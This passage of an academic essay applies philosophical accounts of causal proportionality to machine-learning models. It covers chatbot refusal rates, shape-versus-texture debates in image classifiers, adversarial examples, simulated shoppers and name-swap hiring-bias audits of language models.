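An alternative is cohesion, which requires the different ways of realizing a cause to resemble one another. Michael Strevens applies this requirement to the processes that lead from cause to effect. If the pigeon's brain handled dark and light shades very differently, "dark red" might not be too specific, even though light red would also make the pigeon peck. Strevens takes the standard of resemblance from fundamental physics. Ezra Rubenstein takes it from the higher-level structure of the subject, such as the way colors are arranged by similarity. Carolina Sartorio argues that some real causes are disjunctive. If she is right, cohesion should be a matter of degree, not a condition that every cause must meet.

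For a language model, these proposals suggest different evidence. Two requests may be similar in meaning, or in the activations that lead the model to refuse them. Researchers can measure both similarities, but they still have to decide which one matters. Franklin-Hall also mentions John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can manipulate, but this would exclude very little here because an experimenter can write almost any prompt.

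### Rare exceptions and irrelevant companions

A cause can also fail the test because of irrelevant exceptions. The survey reports an example from Bram Vaassen. A few of the physically possible ways of showing Sophie a red target involve a stray particle with enough momentum to kill her. Strictly, then, red is not enough to make her peck, and "red without a stray particle" is a better cause. Any feature of a prompt is likely to have similar exceptions. For example, some possible requests for a recommendation will contain a strange string of characters that makes the chatbot comply.

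Vaassen defends only half of Yablo's principle. He holds that a cause must be enough for its effect but may contain more detail than the effect requires. On this view, the tile's being scarlet can cause a peck, and a request for a medical recommendation can cause a refusal, but the tile's being colored is too general to cause the peck. This avoids the implausible result that such specific factors are not causes. But the stray particle is a problem for the requirement he keeps, which therefore needs some allowance for abnormal cases.

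The opposite trouble comes from irrelevant details that are always present. "A red target and the existence of black holes" predicts pecking as reliably as "a red target" does, because black holes exist in every situation worth considering. Yablo's comparison between general and specific causes can handle this example, since a red target would still produce a peck in a world without black holes. It does less well with a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The coin's size and shape explain the sound, and its monetary value does not. But coins of different values have different sizes, so the sound also depends on value, in that a coin worth something else would have sounded different. The comparison doesn't apply here because value is neither a more general nor a more specific version of size and shape.

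Prompts written from a template often have many properties that always occur together. If every request for a recommendation in a data set begins "Should I" and no other request does, then "asks for a recommendation" and "begins with *Should I*" pick out the same prompts. The causal partition groups prompts, not descriptions of them, so it can't distinguish the two. To do that, a researcher has to write new prompts that fit only one of the descriptions.

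### Refusal rates that are nearly equal

The chatbot's refusal rates have so far been exactly equal within each group. Real rates would be a little uneven, perhaps like these:

| Topic | Personal recommendation | General information |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Law | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chemistry | 0.91 | 0.09 |

These are all different. "Asks for a recommendation" now covers three different effects, so it has no determinate effect. Changes of one or two percentage points have split the causal partition from two groups, the simplest useful description, into six, the most complicated one available.

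A language model calculates a probability for every next word from the exact text of the prompt, so changing almost any word in the prompt shifts these probabilities slightly. As long as the model chooses its words partly at random, two different prompts will almost never have exactly the same chance of a refusal. Applied strictly, the proportionality criterion therefore puts nearly every prompt in its own group. Small experiments are unlikely to detect these differences, but a researcher can easily run each request 10,000 times, and the gap between refusal rates of 0.90 and 0.88 is then more than four standard errors.

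To see how little the extra groups add, one can measure how much each variable tells us about the behavior. If an outcome has probability p, the uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The information a variable carries is the uncertainty before anyone knows its value minus the average uncertainty afterward. If the six kinds of request are equally common, the chatbot declines half of all requests, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Knowing the exact kind of request lowers it to about 0.478 bits.

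| Variable | Number of groups | Information about declining (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact kind of request | 6 | 0.5217 |
| Asks for a recommendation or not | 2 | 0.5205 |
| Asks for a medical recommendation or not | 2 | 0.1040 |
| Topic | 3 | 0 |

The measure restores the sensible ranking that the strict criterion lost. The variable that was proportional before the rates became uneven keeps 99.8 percent of the information with a third of the groups. Poor variables still score poorly. Topic alone, for example, carries no information about refusals, because the chatbot declines half of the requests on every topic.

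One limit of the measure is that it depends on the mixture of requests. If only one request in a hundred asked for a recommendation, "asks for a recommendation or not" would carry about 0.024 bits, although the chatbot would treat each request exactly as before. Another limit matters because philosophers have used proportionality to argue that general causes can explain better than detailed ones. Gebharter and Eronen (2023) examine this argument in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*. They count one explanation as more powerful than another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened had things been different. But merging groups can never increase the information a variable carries about an effect if the mixture of inputs stays the same. So a measure of this kind can show that a coarse variable is nearly as good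 as a fine one, but any reason to think it better must come from elsewhere.

### Lossy compression

Kinney and Lombrozo (2021), in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, think that people routinely leave out some information about what an effect depends on, and are right to. This is like lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding some of the original, as happens with most digital photographs. For example, people say that smoking causes lung cancer rather than that smoking at least 100,000 high-tar cigarettes over twenty years does. The longer claim captures more of what cancer depends on, but the shorter one is easier to remember and use.

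In Kinney and Lombrozo's main example, one brand of cigarette is slightly more carcinogenic than the others. A variable that distinguishes the brand then carries more information about cancer than "smoker or non-smoker", so proportionality favors it. But a person who wants to avoid cancer should avoid all smoking, and has no use for the distinction. Woodward values informative causal claims because they help people control things. Kinney and Lombrozo argue that, by this standard, he should allow people to ignore differences that don't affect what they would do.

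People might instead be trading proportionality for simplicity. Kinney and Lombrozo find this plausible but doubt that Woodward would accept it, because he distinguishes the simplicity of a description from the kind that helps in choosing between hypotheses. They would rather amend proportionality itself so that the acceptable loss of detail depends on a person's goals.

In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward already treats proportionality as a consideration that others can override. In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, he distinguishes their cases from compression that loses almost nothing. For example, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas summarize the motions of a vast number of molecules. This summary doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and it fails only for arrangements of molecules that have zero probability. He agrees that people often make real trade-offs,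 such as preferring a claim that applies in more places or is easier to discover, remember or communicate. But he doubts that any single standard determines how they should make these trade-offs, and asks what a theory could add if everyone makes them differently.

Language models fall between the gas and the cigarettes. The wording of a prompt makes a small difference in almost every case, whereas the molecular details of a gas matter only in extremely rare ones. In his 2018 paper, Woodward also allows for leaving out factors whose effects are too small to justify the added complication. He grants that this choice involves weighing benefits against drawbacks, though the size of the effects is still a fact about the world.

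When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote in 2021, they knew of no experiment that directly tested whether people compress general causal claims in this way, but they cited several relevant ones. In a 2013 study by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people asked to explain why things belonged to a category tended to rely on one feature that fitted most cases, even though a clumsy combination of features would have fitted all of them. In a 2021 study by Ho and colleagues, people finding their way around obstacles formed a mental picture of the route that left out details irrelevant to their goal. Kinney and Lombrozo have since run their own experiments, in which people tended to accept a coarser causal model when the missing detail was irrelevant to the decisions they faced.

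### Choosing a tolerance

An experimenter who accepts some loss of detail needs to say how much. The simplest tolerance is a limit on how far the rates within a group may differ. With a limit of 0.03, the chatbot's six kinds of request fall into the original two groups. Unlike a margin of error, this limit doesn't shrink as the experimenter collects more data, because it concerns which real differences are worth describing.

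A tolerance can allow several coarsest groupings, while exact equality always gives one. With a limit of 0.02, medical recommendations (0.90) can join legal ones (0.88) or chemical ones (0.91), but all three can't go together because the legal and chemical values differ by 0.03. No fact about the chatbot favors either grouping, so a tolerance brings back some of the arbitrariness that the strict criterion was meant to remove.

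We can instead limit the total information lost, but that total is an average over requests, so it can hide a rare and important exception. Suppose the chatbot declines 90 percent of requests for recommendations and 10 percent of requests for information, except for one unusual kind of information request, which makes up a thousandth of all requests and is declined 90 percent of the time. Ignoring the exception loses about 0.0025 bits, less than 1 percent of the total. A limit of 0.03 on differences in rates would keep the exception separate, as people whose work consists of such requests would want.

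How much detail to keep therefore depends on what somebody needs to decide. In 2019, Kinney proposed a test that compares the amounts a person would pay, before choosing what to do, to learn the value of the fine variable and the value of the coarse one. If the amounts are equal, the extra detail is worth nothing to that person, even if it carries information about the effect.

Suppose a company can pass requests from the chatbot to a human adviser. Each transfer costs $1, and each request that the chatbot declines costs $2 in lost business. The company should transfer any kind of request that the chatbot declines more than half the time. In the table of uneven rates, that means transferring all three kinds of requests for recommendations and none of the requests for information. Learning the topic as well would not change any of these choices, so the company should pay nothing to learn it.

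An auditor might have to check that the chatbot declines at least 89 percent of requests for recommendations on every topic. The group's average of 89.7 percent would pass, but the rate for legal recommendations is 88 percent, which fails. The auditor therefore needs the separate rates for each topic, which the company can ignore. Researchers who publish an experiment seldom know which kind of reader they will have, so they have good reason to report the six rates alongside the two groups.

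## Shape, texture and imperceptible features in image classifiers

The chatbot in the earlier examples is invented, and so are the two features that sort its prompts neatly, topic and type of request. Someone studying a real model has to come up with the features. Researchers faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. They have argued for years about whether these programs rely on an object's shape or its surface texture, and much of the argument is about what counts as each.

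Most of the experiments use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters and combine the results over many layers. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers rely mainly on shape or on texture. On one common view, these networks join simple edges into larger and larger shapes until they reach a whole object.

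The first experiments removed texture from the images, and the networks did much worse than people at recognizing the resulting black silhouettes and line drawings. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed because such images were unfamiliar rather than because they needed texture.

The researchers therefore made pictures that looked more natural but gave contradictory evidence. They used a style-transfer program to repaint one image with the surface patterns of another, for example giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, covering 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. All four networks in the main test had labeled the source pictures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the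 networks' labels into the same 16 categories.

The score is the shape share, S / (S + T), where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture. It excludes answers that match neither, such as "truck" for the cat with elephant skin.

| Viewer | Answers matching shape (%) | Answers matching texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
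| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

They then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The network's shape share rose from 22 to 81 percent, so its design does not fix the preference for texture.

Cue-conflict images can't show how much shape or texture matters in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree. They also don't measure reliance on a third cue. A network that relied mostly on color would still receive a shape share, calculated from whichever of its answers happened to match the image's shape or texture.

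### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict images and in how people recorded their answers. The textures contained color and pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs. Texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than shape did. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers toward shape.

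Burgert and colleagues also distinguish the feature that determines a network's answer when two features conflict from the feature its accuracy depends on. To measure this dependence, they suppressed one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the object's parts, or local shape. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to gray removes color. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons.

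The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| Viewer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

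The basic ResNet-50 still classifies images fairly well without texture but does badly without local shape, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no built-in bias toward texture. If they had used only the 3-by-3 grid, they would have found that shape and texture matter about equally. "Removing shape" is an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to medium. It lowers this network's accuracy by 17 percent or 72 percent, depending on tile size.

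The division between global and local shape is still rough. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the tiles are about 75 pixels wide in one condition and 37 in the other. The smaller tiles also scramble the outline more thoroughly, so the drop to 28 percent does not come from disrupting local shape alone. Shuffling also creates new edges between tiles, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may themselves affect a network.

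The two studies also classify local shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture of many bottles side by side is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the form of an object's parts as shape. If a network responds to small bottle-like outlines wherever they occur, its answers will tend to count as texture-based in the first study and shape-based in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may have come from local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that depends more on small-scale structure than on how the large parts fit together, and neither "shape" nor "texture" describes that dependence well.

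The ranking also changes with the training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on medical images, it depended more on color. With aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture, perhaps because classes such as fields and residential areas look like textures.

### Two replies in 2026

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so people often couldn't tell what the texture was supposed to be.

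They also object to scoring networks by shape's share of the matching answers, because a network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When the CNNs they tested could give any label, the top answer matched the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent. With a restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. Texture's share of the matching answers therefore falls from 84 to 60 percent, even though the input feature stays the same and only the behavioral category changes.

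Their replacement shows one cue at a time, using 6,000 images from ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. A network earns 1 if the correct label is its first choice, 1/2 if its second, 1/3 if its third, and so on. By this measure, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But a network could recognize hourglass outlines and coral patterns equally well and still choose the texture label whenever the two cues conflict, so the two scores measure different things. The new score also depends on how hard the chosen shapes and textures are to recognize.

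Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object to the suppression method instead. If shuffling tiles destroys more information about the category than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further whatever the network relies on. They therefore estimate the damage separately, using hand-designed measurements of each image. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

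1 − J(altered images) / J(original images),

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before. At equal damage, all five of their CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from a warping of the image that suppresses shape. On this evidence, texture matters more after all.

Equalizing the damage can't fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled tiles with warping. The order had already changed for ResNet-50 in their preliminary test, before any matching, when the network kept 64 percent of its accuracy under blurring and 72 percent under warping. The measure of damage is also a choice, and the same blur could count as milder or more severe under other measurements of the images. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the operations, networks, images and measurements they used.

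Given these replies, the claim that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape is too vague to be true or false. A narrower claim can be tested, such as "this network loses 72 percent of its accuracy when someone shuffles 37-pixel tiles."

### Features that people cannot see

People can see all of these candidate features, but adversarial examples suggest that a classifier may also use features that they cannot see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a famous case, a small change made a network label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

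Many researchers had treated such errors as flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations often change something that really does help to identify objects. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for one and y = −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in image x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image:

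average of [ min over small changes δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

If the first average is 0.3 and a small change can always lower y·f(x) by 0.5, the second average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

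They made two versions. In one, they picked each new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave every picture in a class the same wrong label. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
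| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would label 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The fixed rule is the harder test, because it pairs everything a person can see in those pictures with the wrong label. A classifier that learned from them to call dogs "cats" would mislabel the dogs in the test images. The new classifier labeled 43.7 percent of the test images correctly, so it must have learned from the slight alterations.

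Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and it doesn't favor features people recognize, such as a tail or ears. People think the classifier has mislabeled the altered panda because they can't see the distinction it is using. For the same reason, Ilyas and colleagues doubt that an explanation of such a classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

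### Bugs, features and artifacts

The random version of the experiment doesn't rule out visible features. Altering a picture toward "cat" could add a faint trace of a cat's coloring, for example, and a new classifier could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5 percent accuracy with the random labels, so visible features explain part of the result. With the fixed rule, the classifier reached only 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't apply to that version.

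Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for image alterations that would fool one classifier while ten others still gave the correct label. These alterations fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8 percent of the time. Alterations made in the usual way fooled the new classifier 52.1 percent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own alterations, the new classifier got 2.5 percent of the ordinary test right.

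Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Whether an adversarial example comes from a useful feature matters less than it might seem when explaining one particular classifier. Any difference between inputs that changes that classifier's behavior belongs in its causal partition, even if no other classifier responds to it.

Buckner (2020) asks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* whether the useful features are real patterns that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect, or artifacts of deep learning. By an artifact he means a regular product of the way an instrument interacts with the world, such as a lens flare, rather than a pattern in the world or random noise. Another example is the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know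 about the effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, but one who does can use the shift to calculate the train's speed.

It is hard to tell from the relabeling experiment whether imperceptible features are artifacts, because the classifier used to alter the photographs was trained on correct labels. Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the second classifier may just be learning what the first one had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that the altered photographs could pass on knowledge only about non-robust features. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open whether those features belong to the photographs or to the way such networks process them.

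In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without, including filling in missing parts of an image and removing noise from it. They then divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one style of training.

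This counts against treating those features as discoveries about cats and dogs, but not against using them to explain a classifier that learned from labels, since that classifier responds to them.

People can perceive some of what the networks detect. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at various kinds of adversarial images and guessed, from a list, which label a computer had chosen. Their guesses were right well above chance. People may be able to notice some of the distinctions the networks use, but not normally use them to name an object.

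### Learning the partition from the behavior

Chalupka and colleagues learn the causal partition from the behavior itself, without starting from a list of candidate features. Their test case is the one with the two kinds of bar, where only the horizontal kind affects the behavior.

Testing every possible image is impractical. However, the Causal Coarsening Theorem of Chalupka and colleagues shows that the causal partition almost never splits a group of images that predict the same probability of the behavior. An experimenter can therefore test just one image from each predictive group, which takes four tests in the bars example. The experimenter then merges the groups that have the same effect and trains a neural network on the merged groups to classify new images.

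The next step is to learn a manipulator, a procedure that changes an image as little as possible while moving it into a different group. Given an image i and a target effect c, it looks for an image j that minimizes

(1 − α) · |C(j) − c| + α · d(i, j).

Here C(j) is the network's prediction of the effect of j, d(i, j) is the distance between the two images, and α sets the weight given to keeping the change small. The experimenter tries the new images, records the resulting behavior, adds these results to the training data, and repeats.

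In a simulation with the bars, the first manipulator failed almost 40 percent of the time, producing images that the network classified as having a different effect but that left the behavior unchanged. After 20 rounds, the failure rate was about 6 percent, and the manipulator was adding and removing horizontal bars and leaving the vertical ones alone, although both kinds of bar predicted the behavior equally well.

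In the second experiment, the behavior was a human judge's answer to a question about an image of a handwritten digit, such as whether it contained a 7. The manipulator again improved with training, but its changes became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 that people will accept requires redrawing whole strokes.

Chalupka and colleagues did not try the method on a trained classifier. The theorem would save no work there, because an ordinary classifier's label depends only on the image, so the predictive groups are already the causal ones. Making the smallest change that moves an image into another group would also produce an adversarial example. A manipulator that worked perfectly would change the panda's label to "gibbon" by adding what looks like faint noise. That change would cross a real boundary in the classifier's partition, but nobody could describe the boundary.

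If the experimenter chose a measure of distance that treats faint noise as a large change, the manipulator would produce changes that people can see and describe. This choice affects which examples the experimenter looks at but not the partition. In the experiments on shape and texture, by contrast, the experimenter's choices define the groups.

### Distinctions that the candidates miss

Cue-conflict and suppression experiments can rank only the features that researchers choose to test. The ranking may be clear even if none of those features matches a distinction the network makes. Adversarial examples can expose such a mismatch. To a person, the panda has the same outline, fur and colors before and after the alteration, yet the classifier labels the two images differently. So no combination of shape, texture and color, as people judge them, has a determinate effect on the label, however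 finely one divides them.

The relabeling experiment goes further by showing that distinctions nobody had proposed help a classifier label ordinary photographs, but it doesn't identify them individually. "Non-robust" covers every useful feature that a small enough change to an image can reverse, and researchers choose what counts as small with human eyesight in mind. Buckner suggests sorting these features into types, which would begin to divide up a very mixed category.

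Of the methods here, only the one from Chalupka and colleagues finds the groups without starting from candidate features. It produces a network that sorts images, but a researcher still has to compare the images before and after a change and propose a description. This is easy with horizontal bars but may be impossible with faint noise. If the researcher finds a description, a suppression experiment is a good way to test it, because the candidate then comes from the model's behavior rather than the researcher's vocabulary.

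Familiar features miss some distinctions, and how much this matters depends on how much error is tolerable. Ilyas and colleagues also trained classifiers on images that kept mainly robust features, and these classifiers still labeled ordinary pictures well, though Buckner notes that they lost some accuracy. Someone sorting holiday photographs could describe a classifier in terms of visible features and seldom be wrong, but that description would be inadequate for protecting a classifier from deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for the images on which it fails.

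## Changing a name or a price in a prompt

A prompt is made of words that people understand, whereas the distinctions an image classifier uses may be impossible to describe. An experimenter can therefore change one word in a prompt and know exactly how the two texts differ. Describing that change as a change in "price" or "race" is harder to justify, because a model can infer many other things from the same word, and any of them may change its answer.

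### Simulated customers

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of people in surveys and market tests. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested whether a model could predict how often shoppers would buy a product at different prices. They chose 40 grocery products and gave each 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery store, named a product and its price, and asked whether it would buy the product. They asked 50 times at each price and put similar questions to about 1,000 people.

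The people bought less as the price rose. The model's demand curve rose at first and then fell, even with the price of zero left out.

Gui and Toubia then asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiration date. These are reasonable guesses about real stores, where cheap yogurt may well be about to expire. But the experiment was supposed to show what happens when a store changes only one price.

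These guesses show that changing the price is an ambiguous manipulation. "The price is $2" could mean that a store has cut the price of its usual product, that the product is old, or that everything in the store is cheap, and a shopper would respond differently to each. The model made the guesses in answer to separate prompts, so they don't prove what caused the bend in the demand curve.

In the notation for interventions, the researchers wanted P(buy | do(price = $2)), but a model trained mostly on records of ordinary life may give something closer to P(buy | price = $2). Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. No model, however capable, can then answer both correctly.

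The upside-down U still correctly describes how changing the price in this prompt changes GPT-4o-mini's answers, but it is wrong as a prediction about shoppers. The same edit can be a clean intervention on the text a model receives and a poor one on the price a simulated customer faces.

### Stating the background or the design

One remedy is to state the background in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to infer it. When Gui and Toubia described each customer's age, income, household and other details, the demand curve came closer to the human one but still didn't match it. They then fixed the price of a brand competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Mentioning the competitor's price in the prompt had made it decisive, although real shoppers often don't check it.

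Adding more detail about the customers had a similar drawback. When the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about real survey participants, the model's predicted purchase probabilities were off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how easily each person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but adding another 15 traits, including attitudes to risk and the environment, raised it to 0.193. Stating a feature in the prompt holds it fixed but can also change how much it matters.

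Gui and Toubia had more success when they described the experiment to the model, telling it that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer would see only one price. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397. It also helped every other model they tried, up to GPT-4.1 from 2025, by 1 to more than 60 percent. Training GPT-4o-mini on the human answers helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 without the description and 0.113 with it.

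However, the comparison between the two prompts is itself confounded, because the model's role also changed. The original prompt gave it the role of a customer, while the new one gave it the role of an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role. A third prompt, with the expert role but no mention of randomization, would help separate the two effects.

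### Résumés that differ only in the name

Name-swap audits use the same kind of edit to look for discrimination. The method comes from a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They made 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black name and the other a White one. They gave each model one candidate at a time and had it output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

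The race gap is the percentage of "yes" answers for White names minus the percentage for Black names, so only pairs with two different answers affect it. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Its gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The gender gap compares male and female names the same way.

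| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names, and most favored Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training caused it. They had only one model from 2023, so the evidence about the older generation is limited.

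Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found smaller differences in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests to rate, accept or rank job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The models may have a slight preference, but it is too small to matter for most applicants. The rankings of borrowers and patients were less precise, so they could have hidden larger gaps.

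### What else a name signals

In *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they inferred from 30 names used in such an audit. The volunteers always identified the intended race and nearly always the intended gender. They also judged Black names to be lower in social status 56 percent of the time but never judged White names that way. They took 95 percent of the Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad, and found the Black names less familiar than the others and the White names hardest to pronounce. Ten volunteers are too few for precise figures, but a name clearly conveys more than race and gender.

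Models also differ in what they infer from a name. One model that Morla and colleagues tested judged 93 percent of the Black names to be lower in status, and another judged none of them to be. The same audit could therefore manipulate different things in different models. In an invented example, a Black name raises a candidate's chance of an interview by 2 percentage points, but seeming lower in status reduces it by 3. If a model judges a share s of the Black names to be lower in status, the average effect in the audit is 2 − 3s points. That is −0.8 for the first model and +2 for the second, although both respond to race and status in the same way.

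Status could also have the opposite effect. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audit tools on ten models and tested social class separately from gender. The models tended to favor working-class candidates over elite ones, one of the largest effects in the study. Some of the preference for Black names in recent models may therefore be a preference for candidates who seem to be working class, and an audit that changes only the name can't distinguish the two.

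Choosing names more carefully can help separate the signals. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) used US records to build balanced pairs of first names, which kept differences in age and gender separate. They asked six models to complete a sentence with one name from each pair and collected 300,000 answers. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The models preferred White names, unlike most of the models in the hiring audit. The two results don't conflict, because completing a sentence and choosing whom to interview are different behaviors.

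Another way is to state some of what the model might otherwise infer from the name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes start-up founders by name, pronouns and university, and combines six ethnic or national origins with two levels of education and universities in three countries. The model then has less reason to guess a founder's education from the name. But the prompt still omits the founder's family background, and the Coca-Cola example suggests that stating a feature may give it extra weight.

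Researchers can also remove the names that seem most likely to distort the results. In a study of hiring, Morla and colleagues found that White male names scored lowest in the four sets of results that showed a reliable difference. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was at most 2.7 points out of 100. Difficulty of pronunciation might explain this, so they dropped every name with the surname Schroeder, including the one that was hardest to pronounce. White male names still scored lowest in three of the four sets, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

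Dividing names into more groups can create an apparent bias. If scores are drawn at random from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups of names with the difference between two identical runs. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from having six groups instead of two.

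### When the whole bundle is the right variable

Some researchers don't think these signals need to be separated. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) argues that researchers should treat race as a bundle of components rather than a single fixed trait. On this view, class is part of the bundle, and a better experiment would not remove it.

The argument is strong when the question is how real applicants are treated. An applicant named Lakisha Washington can't submit a name that signals her race and nothing else. If a screening program rejects her because it associates her name with poverty, she has still lost an interview because of her name. The total effect of the name is what matters to her, so answering this question doesn't require separating the effects of race and class.

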